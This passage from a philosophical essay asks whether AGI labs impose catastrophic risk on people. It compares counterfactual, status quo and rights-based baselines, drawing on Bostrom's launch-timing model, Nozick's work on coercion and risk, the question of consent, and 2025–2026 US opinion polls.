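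- If all the labs stop, the chance is 1 in 100.
- If Lab A had never existed, the other labs would have learned less about safety, which adds 3 points. They would also have faced less competition and moved more slowly, which removes 3 points. The chance is 10 in 100.

| What happens instead of Lab A building | Chance of catastrophe (invented) | Effect of Lab A building, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
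| Lab A stops quietly | 11 in 100 | lower by 1 |
| Lab A stops and campaigns for a halt | 8 in 100 | higher by 2 |
| All labs stop | 1 in 100 | higher by 9 |
| Lab A was never founded | 10 in 100 | no difference |

Stopping now would not undo the race that Lab A has already helped to speed up, so continuing to run the lab has different effects from founding it. A lab could therefore be worth keeping open even if founding it was a mistake, or the reverse. Its good record so far would not show that it should train the next model.

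The second row depends heavily on the campaign's chance of success. If that chance is p, the risk after stopping is 11 − 10p in 100, which is below 10 in 100 when p exceeds 0.1. With these numbers, Lab A can say that it lowers the risk only if it thinks a public campaign has less than a 1 in 10 chance of causing a halt.

### Which world is the closest?

Under the counterfactual account, the right one of these comparisons is, in principle, the one with the closest world in which the lab doesn't build. For Lab A, this cannot be the third row, because removing one company's work does not remove everyone's. It is harder to decide whether the lab stops quietly or publicly in that world.

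Hanna's point about Archie applies here because what a lab would do after stopping depends on why it stopped. A company that ran out of money might close with little comment, but one whose leaders had concluded that AGI was too dangerous would be much more likely to say so. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, and the company has said that it would sound the alarm in such a case. If those statements are sincere, then in the closest world where Anthropic stops for safety reasons, it probably also campaigns. When the company calculates what a pause would achieve, it should not assume that it would keep quiet.

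Immerman's demand for a neutral baseline instead favors comparing building with quietly stopping. A lab that gives up its business and campaigns for everyone's safety is arguably doing people a service, so building may look harmful by comparison only because the lab has failed to be generous. This is fair, but it would be odd to call a quiet stop neutral if the lab knew of a grave danger and said nothing. Whether a warning counts as generosity depends on what the lab owes people, which the counterfactual account doesn't determine.

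The baseline also depends on how others would react. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disagrees in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* with Amodei's view that pausing is infeasible and undesirable. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer of an international slowdown is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race ahead, work would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind. Lifland is proposing a much wider pause than one company's, but his argument shows that a calculation can go wrong if it treats others' plans as fixed, because a pause may change those plans.

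### Nothing from each lab, a great deal from all of them

Even if everyone agreed on the facts, the account would have an odd consequence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five equally careful labs are building AGI and the chance of catastrophe is 10 in 100. If any one lab stopped, the other four would take over its customers, staff and computer chips, and the chance would still be 10 in 100. If all five stopped, it would be 1 in 100.

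Each lab's contribution, measured by R − R*, is 10 − 10 = 0. The five contributions add up to zero, yet the labs together add 9 points to everyone's risk. The arithmetic is correct, because the difference a group makes need not equal the sum of the differences its members make. The problem is that each lab's baseline includes the work of the other four, so each lab can use the others' work to excuse its own.

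Every lab can claim that another would build AGI if it didn't, including labs that can't claim to be more careful than their replacement. A reckless company can therefore use the same excuse as a careful one, as long as its rivals are just as reckless.

The labs' situation resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by pressing on whatever the others do, although all of them would do better if they all held back. This helps explain why companies that want a slowdown may keep racing. But the dilemma is about what is good for the players, while the counterfactual account is supposed to be about what happens to the people they endanger. The risk to someone who has never worked for a lab has risen by 9 points, yet on the counterfactual account no company imposed any of that increase.

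The problem has the same form as the two fires in *Kingston*, and the idea of harm in one respect doesn't obviously solve it. In Hanna's version, two people shoot a victim at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have caused the same instant, painless death. Such a death is bad mainly because it deprives the victim of future good, but the victim would have lost that good even if one of the shooters hadn't fired.

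Hanna suspects that the remedy is an account of when several events harm a person together, such as the philosopher Neil Feit's account of plural harm. The two shots would then be harmful as a group, and each would be a harm in one respect because it belongs to that group. Similarly, one could say that the five labs together impose 9 points of risk, but this leaves open how much of that risk, if any, a person may hold against a single lab.

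## The status quo baseline: the present world and where it is heading

The status quo baseline compares AGI with the world as it already is. It therefore seems to avoid the need to guess how a lab's rivals, its staff and several governments would react if that lab were absent. But the baseline can mean either a snapshot of today or the trajectory the world is on, and the two can give different answers.

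Whether the baseline is the present state or its trajectory matters whenever something is already changing. For example, chemotherapy makes a man whose cancer causes no symptoms yet worse off than he is today, since it brings nausea and hair loss, but it may save him from dying of the cancer. Doctors use the trajectory as their baseline, and so do most people who defend AGI by pointing to its medical benefits. Using the present state supports a different defence, that the labs already exist and anyone who wants to stop them is the one proposing a change.

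### The snapshot and whoever moved first

Closing the labs would take away their models and the work that depends on them, so under the snapshot reading, advocates of closure have to justify it.

Bostrom's paper on the timing of superintelligence contains something like this reading. It lists fourteen ways in which a pause in AI development, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Work might shift to less scrupulous developers. The institutions set up to enforce a pause might push the world towards totalitarianism. Leading AI firms might band together, play down the danger and sideline safety researchers. A government planning a pause should take all of these possibilities seriously. But if the question is who endangers whom, the last is an odd objection to a pause, because the harm would come from the companies' own choices.

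Bostrom also measures some delays from the date when a launch would happen "by default", that is, if nobody sped up or paused the work. This default is a forecast, and he attributes it partly to investment driven by intense competition. Even if the race does continue as forecast, the developers in it may still need to justify taking part.

The main objection to the snapshot is that it rewards whoever moved first. Suppose two companies want to build hotels on a beach that a village shares. One asks the villagers for permission. The other sends in bulldozers at night and has laid the foundations by morning. If the baseline is how things stand that morning, the first company has to justify changing the beach, and so do the villagers who want the foundations removed. The company that built without asking has nothing to justify, so other companies would soon learn not to ask.

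Still, people come to rely on arrangements that began badly. If the hotel has stood for 30 years and half the village works there, pulling it down would hurt people who had no part in building it. Suddenly closing the labs would likewise hurt customers and staff. These losses matter to how quickly a lab should be closed and who should pay for it, but much less to whether the lab may build something that nobody relies on yet.

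A strict snapshot of the present includes companies trying to build AGI but not AGI itself, so building it would change the present at least as much as stopping the work would. On this baseline, the default is to keep today's models and build nothing more powerful, which few people at the labs would welcome. The baseline may also appeal to us partly because of status quo bias, a preference for existing arrangements just because they exist. Anyone who claims that the arrival of AGI is no change has to rely on where the world is heading.

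### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom's paper is the fullest defence of AGI that uses the world's current trajectory as the baseline. He disputes other writers' comparison of launching superintelligence to Russian roulette, because a player who puts the revolver down goes home in good health, and he thinks nobody alive is in that position. He compares our situation to that of a patient with advanced coronary artery disease. Without a bypass operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of a fatal heart attack that adds up over time. The operation carries a much higher immediate risk of death, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many more years in better health. Bostrom thinks superintelligence could offer people a similar benefit by providing cures for all diseases and treatments that restore old people to youthful health.

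He supports the analogy with a simple calculation. Life expectancy at birth is about 73 years worldwide and the median age is a little over 30, so he gives the average person another 40 years. If superintelligence works as intended, he supposes that medicine will hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. This is about 0.07% a year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching then gives people (1 − x) × 1,400 more years on average, and never launching gives them 40. Launching increases life expectancy if

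(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The 1,400-year figure attracted a lot of criticism. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #156 Part 2*, calls it a serious error, because today's death rate for 20-year-olds makes no sense as an estimate for a world with superintelligence. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even if the risk is high. Even with 400 years instead of 1,400, the limit would still be 90%.

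The result changes much more if superintelligence does little about ageing. Suppose it adds only 20 years, so that people can expect 60 more years instead of 40. The highest acceptable risk is then 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If life after the launch were also twice as good as life now, the limit would be about 67%.

### Now, later or never

All these limits apply only to a choice between launching now and never launching. If safety research makes a launch less dangerous each year, people may do better to wait, although some of them will die in the meantime. In Bostrom's next model, each person's yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The chance of catastrophe starts at p and shrinks at a continuous rate r, which is about 0.105 if the risk falls by 10% a year. Life expectancy is then highest with a delay, in years, of

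t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or with no delay if this comes out negative. In words, waiting is worthwhile for as long as the gain from further safety work exceeds the loss from leaving people exposed to ordinary causes of death.

An immediate launch is therefore best only if p is at most (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). This limit is the paper's 97% only if there is no safety progress. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the limit is about 19%, and if it falls by 50% a year, the limit is just over 3%.

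Bostrom then supposes that people care less about years of life that lie further in the future. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the distant centuries that a successful launch would add lose nearly all their value, while the next few decades, which a catastrophe would take away, keep much of theirs. For a choice between now and never, the limit falls from 97% to about 44%. When waiting is possible, discounting often lengthens the best delay:

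| Fall in risk each year | Initial risk | Best delay, no discounting | Best delay, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | none | none |
| 1% | 50% | none | 29.1 years |
| 1% | 95% | 31.4 years | 92.9 years |
| 10% | 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 10% | 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |

The 31.4 years in the third row is a correction. The paper gives 14.3, and a commenter who rebuilt Bostrom's model found the mistake.

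Assuming a constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year also overstates the harm of short delays. It implies that about 2.5% of people die in the first year of waiting, but the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites come to about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's 8.3 billion people. The actual rate is lower because most people are not yet old. With that rate, and risk falling by 10% a year, at least a brief wait is worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 6%, rather than 19%.

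More elaborate versions of the model account for risk aversion and for changes in the pace of safety research. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. He also expects safety research to speed up once researchers have a real AGI to study, then slow down after they have solved the easier problems. In many of his scenarios, the best course, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and then delay full deployment for some months or a few years.

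### Andreessen's version

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a similar but blunter comparison in an October 2023 manifesto for "techno-optimism". He wrote that any slowing of AI will cause deaths. Fortune (2023) reported that he called deaths "a form of murder" if an AI could have prevented them but was stopped from existing. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes his view that medicine is still in the stone age compared with what human and machine intelligence could achieve together.

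A second article in Fortune (2023) raised the question of lives that AI might end. If AI could save lives and had no chance of causing a catastrophe, more people would die with every delay. But with a 20% risk of catastrophe that falls by 10% a year, even Bostrom's undiscounted model favours waiting eight months. Andreessen's claim that any delay means more deaths is therefore too strong on the assumptions of Bostrom, who largely shares his hopes.

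Whether slowing AI counts as "murder" also depends on the baseline. Andreessen starts from a future in which AI advances at full speed and the cures arrive, so anyone who slows it down takes something away from the sick. Compared with today, the sick lose nothing they already had. Perry was unsure what to say about someone who stops a sick person from recovering naturally, and delaying a cure that nobody has invented is even harder to call murder.

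### Which future is the trajectory?

The world's current course includes what the labs are doing. If AGI is coming because several companies are racing to build it, then people already face both the danger and the prospect of cures, and a lab that carries on as planned changes nothing. Under this version of the trajectory, as under the snapshot, stopping counts as the departure from the baseline. This version also lets a lab include its own plans in the baseline used to judge them.

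Bostrom instead removes superintelligence from the forecast but keeps disease and old age, which eventually kill everyone. That is a sensible way to ask whether superintelligence would be good for people, but it makes the baseline a counterfactual in which every developer stops. A single lab can't use it to describe the result of its own withdrawal.

A forecast that leaves out AGI also has to include what people would do instead over the next 40 years. One commenter complained that Bostrom treats other advances in medicine as a side issue, and another that he offers a false choice between superintelligence and no progress, when narrower AI tools might bring many of the same benefits. The paper does consider medical progress without AGI. Bostrom writes that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch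 AGI. Most people could expect to live that long, and they would lose less by waiting 50 years than people would lose by waiting ten years today. In the discussion he agreed that progress against ageing, or in freezing the dead for later revival, would justify a slower timetable, but he thought progress against ageing had been slow so far and that few people would choose to be frozen.

We must also choose whether to measure life expectancy or the risk of immediate death. In Bostrom's simple model, a launch with a 20% risk of killing everyone that day still raises life expectancy from 40 years to 1,120. A launch might therefore be in people's interests and still impose a grave risk on them.

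One way to deny this is to count only whether people die, not when. Decker does this in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* when he describes extinction as a reshuffling of deaths that were going to happen anyway. But if imposing a risk on people means raising their chance of ever dying, then murderers impose no risk on their victims, who would all have died eventually. A reader of Decker's essay objected that if the people alive now are the ones who matter, moving their deaths forward is a very big deal. Bostrom avoids this problem by counting the years of life people lose.

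### Only people now alive

Those years belong only to people alive today. Bostrom calls this the person-affecting perspective, which gives people who might be born later no weight of their own. He states this near the start of the paper and leaves an analysis that includes future generations for later work, which he says he might never do.

The restriction matters a great deal, because Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that if all possible future people count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept a higher risk.

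Oliver Habryka objected that, under the restriction, earlier generations should have staked everything on a faint chance of immortality. Mowshowitz said it also implies that humanity should accept universal infertility in exchange for one more second of life for everyone now living. Bostrom replied that he would not call the person-affecting view correct, or endorse it all things considered. He regards it as one part of a more plausible view, and as closer to how governments behave than a view that gives equal weight to everyone who might ever live. That comparison seems right, but governments can care less about future people without being indifferent to whether there are any.

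Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* calls Bostrom's statement of his limits a "deniability clause" that lets him recommend haste and then say he was only exploring a perspective. Bostrom does write that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but some readers took it as support for haste. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) reports that Beff Jezos, a leading advocate of building AI as fast as possible, praised him for endorsing acceleration.

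A commenter changed one assumption to test how much the restriction matters, supposing that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay for people who care only about themselves is eight months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Giving up a tenth of that leaves 1,008 years and allows a delay of 11 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 6%. People who would give up half their life expectancy would wait at least 28 years in every case the commenter examined. So someone can accept Bostrom's figures for disease and ageing, care only moderately about future people, and still reject a quick launch.

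Some of these concerns belong to people already alive. Jan Kulveit, another participant in the discussion, pointed out that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. Counting years of life, even weighted by quality, leaves these wishes out. Bostrom answered that he had considered people's concern for their families. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but her grandchildren may want an earlier one for hers, and he thinks the two roughly cancel out. He added that AI might help people understand the world better, and that the wish for humanity to survive belonged in the analysis he had set aside.

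This last answer concedes a lot. If a woman alive today wants humanity to outlast her, a catastrophe would frustrate her wish whether or not unborn people count. It is hard to know how strong such wishes are. As evidence that they are weak, one commenter cited falling birth rates and a survey in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad. On the other side, Mowshowitz cites a poll in which most respondents would accept only a risk below 1%, though he doubts that people facing the real choice would be that strict.

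### Killing 97% to extend the lives of 3%

In a footnote, Bostrom says the probability of doom can also stand for the share of humanity a launch is expected to kill. A commenter on Bostrom's paper used this footnote against the simple model. Suppose someone could give 3% of people 1,400 more years by killing the other 97%. People would then have an average of 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years left, slightly more than the 40 years they have now. The model therefore favours the massacre for the same reason it favours a launch with a 97% risk of killing everyone.

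The commenter thinks that almost everybody would find the massacre horrifying, and that Bostrom's gamble is in one way worse. The survivors of the massacre could have children and rebuild, whereas the gamble has a 97% chance of leaving nobody alive. The commenter concludes that anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should prefer the massacre to the gamble, and that anyone who rejects the massacre should reject the gamble too.

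Bostrom replied that he never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable. The simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and it leaves out how gains and losses are distributed. Even if a lottery gave everyone the same chance of survival, the massacre would leave some people with 1,400 years of life and most with none, and some egalitarians object to that inequality in itself. This is a fair reply about the simple model, but the commenter answered that launching at a high risk is also optimal in the later models. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch in the version without discounting comes while the chance of killing everyone is still 32%.

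Bostrom also suggested that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from "allowing technological progress to continue", even if the consequences are the same. Many philosophers would agree that killing is worse than letting die. But the distinction helps only those who stand aside, such as a government that decides not to ban AGI. A lab that launches a superintelligence isn't allowing progress to continue, because the launch is its own act. Describing the launch as something the lab merely allows treats AGI as the default course of events, which needs no justification. Anyone who defends AGI as one unilateral option among others can't describe the launch that way, because the third premise of that defence is that neither building nor holding back is the default.

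### Who is the patient?

Kulveit objected that Bostrom's analysis leaves out the heart patient's choice about whether to have surgery, as if a planner were setting the date without asking the patient. Bostrom disagreed. He said that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but that setting out the costs and benefits still helps, and that one can do the same for AGI without saying who ought to decide. He added that the process that settles the question for AGI will probably not be fully legitimate anyway.

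This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it also limits what a lab can conclude from it. Showing that an operation would benefit a patient doesn't show that the surgeon may perform it. Another commenter noted that this surgery, if it fails, also kills everyone else. People's interests in the operation also differ, as Bostrom's own section on distribution makes clear. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose, so he thinks they should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable.

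In the simple model with a 3% discount rate, someone who expects to live another five years would be better off with an immediate launch than with none at any risk below about 87%. For someone who expects another 60 years, the limit is about 34%. At a risk of 50%, the launch would therefore benefit the first person in expectation and harm the second, and neither could accept or refuse it alone. Bostrom notes that giving extra weight to the worse off would favour an earlier date. That might be a fair way to settle the conflict, but somebody would have to make that decision for everyone. Häggström finds no mention of consent in Bostrom's paper and would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before a launch.

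## The rights baseline: what people are owed and have agreed to

If everyone on Earth freely agreed to the launch of a superintelligence, it would be odd to say that the lab was imposing the danger on them, however great the danger was. The historical, counterfactual and status quo baselines don't account for that agreement, because they compare only how well people fare. The rights baseline compares people's situation with the one they would be in if everyone had done their duty, and our duties to others depend partly on what they have agreed to. Feinberg made this kind of comparison when he asked how the taxi passenger would have fared with a careful driver.

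### Threats, offers and duties

Much of the theory comes from a debate about coercion. Kiener's *Coercion* defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they don't comply, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off if they do. Telling the two apart requires a baseline. The philosopher Robert Nozick shaped the modern debate with his 1969 article "Coercion", which distinguished two baselines, the course of events one would normally expect and the course morality requires. They usually coincide. When a robber demands "your money or your life", it is a threat on both baselines, because people don't normally get shot for keeping their wallets and it would be wrong to shoot them for it.

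Nozick then imagines an owner who beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave does. One day the owner says he will skip the next beating if the slave performs a certain task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, because the owner has no right to beat the slave or to own him. If the normal course of events were always the baseline, the owner could turn a threat into an offer just by beating the slave every day.

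Nozick's solution was to use whichever course the recipient prefers as the baseline. The slave prefers not to be beaten, so he faces a threat. Kiener notes that the philosopher Daniel Lyons criticised this reliance on preferences, and the rule works badly for AGI. Suppose we expect the labs to build AGI, but morality requires them to wait for people's agreement. A dying patient may prefer that they build, while a healthy parent of young children prefers that they wait. Under Nozick's rule, the patient's baseline is that the labs build, and the parent's is that they wait. Building then leaves only the parent worse off than their baseline, while waiting leaves only the patient worse off.

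The legal philosopher Alan Wertheimer (1987) gave morality a larger role. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a teaching handout on his book, describes someone who proposes to save a drowning man for $10,000. This is an offer compared with what would otherwise happen, since the man would drown. But if the rescuer already has a duty to save him, it is a threat compared with what morality requires. Wertheimer also considered a third baseline, how the proposal feels to the person who receives it, and thought that the right baseline depends on why we are asking. Anderson (2023), in *Notes to Coercion*, interprets him as saying that we need the moral baseline to decide when coercion is wrong. Critics of the labs are also asking a question about wrongdoing.

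Two cases in Garnett's *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad* (2018) support Wertheimer. In the first, a private pharmacist sells a customer urgently needed medicine for a reasonable $50. In the second, a publicly funded pharmacist who has a duty to dispense the medicine for free demands $50 for it. Both customers have little choice but to pay, yet only the second can fairly demand the money back, apparently because that customer alone had a right to free medicine.

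Some people would rather keep morality out of the baseline. *Coercion* (2026), a handout on Nozick's article, finds the slave case unconvincing and suggests calling the owner's proposal an immoral offer. This relabels the proposal, but we still have to know what the owner owes the slave to see why it is immoral.

### Nozick on risky acts

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick held that people have strong rights against injury and theft, and asked how small a chance of violating such a right is itself a violation. A fixed limit on the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity would forbid too much. Stealing a pin violates the owner's rights, so the limit could be no higher than the harm of losing a pin. Almost any chance of killing someone would exceed that limit, so the rule would forbid driving.

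He described three policies for risky acts. A society can prohibit an act and punish anyone who does it, even if nobody gets hurt. It can permit the act as long as the agent compensates anyone who is injured. Or it can permit the act as long as the agent compensates everyone at risk, including those who escape unharmed.

A rule that requires compensation only for people who are actually injured cannot work for extinction. Nozick recognized that such a rule in effect forbids any act whose victims nobody could compensate.

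Paying everyone in advance is at least possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people would accept a 1 in 100 chance of dying for $10,000 each. Paying eight billion people would cost $80 trillion, well over half of the world's annual economic output, and many people would want far more or refuse at any price. A lab could reply that AGI itself is the compensation, since it would give everyone a chance of the long and healthy life that Bostrom describes. For someone who is old or ill, that chance might outweigh the risk.

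Nozick had two reasons for thinking that even full compensation may not be enough to permit an act. One is that people dread some acts even when they know they will be compensated, and if a society permitted such acts, everyone would have to live with the dread. Many people do fear advanced AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

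His other reason concerns bargaining. If I may take your bicycle as long as I pay just enough to leave you no worse off, I keep all the gains from the exchange. If I had to ask first, you could hold out for a share of them. A lab that decides alone how to compensate people for the risk they bear takes this bargaining power away from them, even if it intends to be generous.

Nozick also thought that people who forbid a risky activity for their own safety sometimes owe compensation to the person they stop. His example is someone with epilepsy who is forbidden to drive. Driving is an ordinary activity that is hard to do without, so those who gain from the ban should compensate the person for the disadvantage. He did not extend this to people who want to play Russian roulette on others or use an unusually dangerous manufacturing process. Building AGI is much closer to the manufacturing process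 than to driving, so a government that banned it would probably owe the labs little under Nozick's principle, even though he was a libertarian who wanted minimal government.

### Is there a right not to face this risk?

People may have a right against a mere risk even if Perry is correct that exposing someone to risk does not in itself harm them. Rowe (2021), in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, agrees with Perry but thinks that the exposure can still wrong them. In one of Rowe's examples, a woman drives home drunk and narrowly misses a pedestrian, who never notices. She plausibly wrongs him, although he is no worse off.

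Rowe uses another example to argue that the risk is not a harm. A machine containing twenty lottery balls will shoot a man if it draws number 13. Suppose a perfect predictor knows that the machine will draw a different number. If someone looking after the man's interests knew this too, they would pay nothing to have the machine switched off, so the risk alone does not seem to damage those interests. Rowe thinks this makes imposing a risk less wrong than if risks were harms, but doesn't make it permissible.

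A right against every risk, however small, would be absurd. Häggström would not object to a new AI model that had a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation. Crossing a street is probably more dangerous to the world, since small events can have large effects, as when a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped start the First World War. He is less comfortable with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. That amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, though he doubts that this calculation alone can settle the matter.

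The computer scientist Scott Aaronson sets a much higher limit. He would not halt AI development for an extinction risk below 2%, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

It is hard to say exactly how much risk infringes people's rights, but some estimates of the risk from AGI are far above any plausible threshold. Häggström puts the current risk in double digits, and reports that Amodei put it at between 10% and 25% in 2023. Someone who accepts those figures can hardly say that the risk is too small to infringe anyone's rights. They could still argue that AGI's benefits justify the infringement, but they would have to show that this is so. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a billion could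 accept the same right and deny that the labs come close to infringing it. Häggström thinks developers should have to show, before they release a model, that the risk is small.

### Is there a right to the cures?

If a passer-by has a duty to save the drowning man, then leaving him to drown puts him below the rights baseline. A defender of AGI could say that people dying of disease are in the same position, and that a lab able to save them has a duty to try.

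Throwing someone overboard violates their rights, but Anderson finds it harder to say whether refusing a drowning man an easy rescue violates his. The refusal may be callous without violating a right. AGI is also far from an easy rescue, since it would be expensive, might fail, and might kill people who had never asked for help. A duty to carry out easy rescues therefore doesn't imply a duty to build AGI.

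Medicine is a closer comparison. If a drug company abandons research on a promising treatment because it costs too much, patients may die who would have lived. We may think less of the company, but few people would say it violated the patients' rights. If the company instead tested the drug on people without telling them, it would violate their rights even if the drug worked.

In *Are Markets Coercive?* (2026), the philosopher Matt Zwolinski objects to one account of coercion because it implies that anyone who refuses to donate a kidney coerces the patient who needs it. A lab's computers are not part of anybody's body, so a lab has less reason to refuse help than someone asked for a kidney. Still, the example shows that even a desperate need doesn't automatically give someone a right to another person's help.

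The defender's best support may come from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. This is a good reason to distribute a cure fairly once it exists. It is a weaker reason to think that a particular company must develop the cure, least of all by a method that endangers everyone. Governments may have stronger duties, such as funding medical research. But a government's duty to protect its own citizens' health would not entitle it to risk the lives of people in other countries.

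If people have a right not to face this risk, and nobody has a right to have a lab create the cures, then building AGI without people's permission imposes a risk on them under the rights baseline, because it leaves them with less than they are entitled to. Declining to build it imposes nothing, since it doesn't deprive anyone of something they are owed.

The loss of a cure still matters. Garnett distinguishes being wronged from suffering something bad. In one of his cases, a man in extreme poverty sells a kidney for $1,000 to a buyer who did nothing to cause his poverty. Many people would say the man suffers a kind of coercion, though he had no right to the buyer's money. His life goes worse because he is in the buyer's power, even if the buyer stays within their rights. Similarly, someone who dies for lack of a cure suffers something terrible even if nobody wronged them. A government deciding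 what to do about AGI should count that loss, which the rights baseline leaves out.

### Asking eight billion people

People can waive a right by consenting. The taxi driver in Häggström's example could jump the bridge with a clear conscience if all the passengers understood the danger and wanted to go. Doctors rely on the same principle when they ask a patient to consent to an operation. This principle is difficult to extend from one patient to everyone alive.

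Häggström draws here on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's 2006 paper *Informed consent out of context*. If each person may refuse, a single refusal stops the project, and Häggström thinks this veto would halt technological progress. If a refusal doesn't stop the project, Hansson thinks we should not call the procedure informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

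Häggström concludes that the medical idea of consent does not suit engineering on this scale. He thinks the closest parallel in the literature is geoengineering, a deliberate change to the climate that would also affect almost everyone. But he does not think this leaves the labs free to do as they please. Even if AGI killed nobody, he expects it to disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society, and he thinks it would be unjust to do this to people without a democratic decision. He wants AI risk to be central to election campaigns and voters to be well informed about it, but when he wrote in August 2025, he saw neither.

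By late 2026, the subject had at least become an election issue. Days before the US midterms, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that fears about AI could influence the result. Congress could also decide the matter by passing a law. According to Common Dreams, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would ban superintelligent AI and halt advanced AI development until a new regulator has set safety rules.

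People who lose a vote of this kind have still not consented, so it does not answer Hansson, but it does give the decision a different kind of authority. Citizens who vote against a tax still have to pay it, partly because they had a say and can try to repeal it later. That authority is weaker for AGI, because a catastrophe could not be undone and the roughly 96% of people who live outside the United States have no say in an American election. Collective consent to AGI would therefore probably need an agreement among many countries and a way for people to change their minds before a launch.

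### What people say they want

Surveys can show whether a majority would be likely to consent, though they can't replace anyone's actual consent. The most detailed is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Before answering, respondents read that "superhuman AI" means systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", that supporters expect enormous benefits, and that critics warn of extreme risks. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that only 5% wanted such AI as quickly as possible.

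The 2026 surveys asked different questions. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked whether people agreed that companies should first be able to control such AI. The Bryson Gillette survey that Mousicos describes asked about superintelligent AI, meaning AI that outdoes people in almost every field, from science to planning and persuasion. Common Dreams reports a poll by the firm Data for Progress on the Sanders and Casar bill.

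| Survey | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | How superhuman AI should be developed | 30% never; about 34% only once it is shown to be safe and controllable; 16% through normal business or as fast as possible |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters | Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show control | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
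| Mousicos, September 2026 | 1,000 registered US voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose |
| Common Dreams, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely US voters | The bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | US adults | What US companies should do about the pace of AI | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated; 47% slow down |

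In the 2025 survey, 58% of respondents called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI, while 66% called possible human extinction a good reason not to. Most people seem to want the benefits, but only after superhuman AI is proven safe.

Other polls suggest that more people want a slowdown than a complete stop, as CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten want AI kept under human control.

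The wording of a poll question makes a large difference, because support for a policy depends on the baseline it is compared with. The AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's and another policy. The ban lost by 21% to 66% when the alternative was mandatory safety standards, but won by 63% to 17% when the alternative was no regulation. None of the questions in the table covers the choice that some labs think they face, which is whether a careful lab should build superintelligence if a careless one would otherwise do so.

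These polls warrant caution for other reasons too. The Future of Life Institute campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, and the AI Policy Institute recruited its sample from opt-in online panels. People also tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them, which may have inflated the 82%. But the surveys come from several organisations with different methods, and none found a majority for building superintelligence under present conditions. If collective consent requires at least majority support, the labs don't have it in the United States, and the polls don't show what people elsewhere think.

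Respondents to the 2025 survey most often chose international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations to decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI. The companies developing it came fourth.

### The charge of circularity

Critics of the labs argue that building AGI is wrong because it imposes a risk. On the rights baseline, it imposes a risk because it gives people less safety than the labs owe them. But anyone who says the labs owe people this safety seems to have already judged that building is wrong. A defender of AGI could just as easily assume that the sick have a right to its cures, and conclude that holding back, rather than building, imposes the risk.

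Kiener reports the same charge against accounts of coercion that build in moral judgments. Zwolinski makes a version of it against libertarians who say that free markets involve no coercion because nobody in them violates anyone's rights. If property rights are part of the definition of coercion, the absence of coercion can't help show that those property rights are fair.

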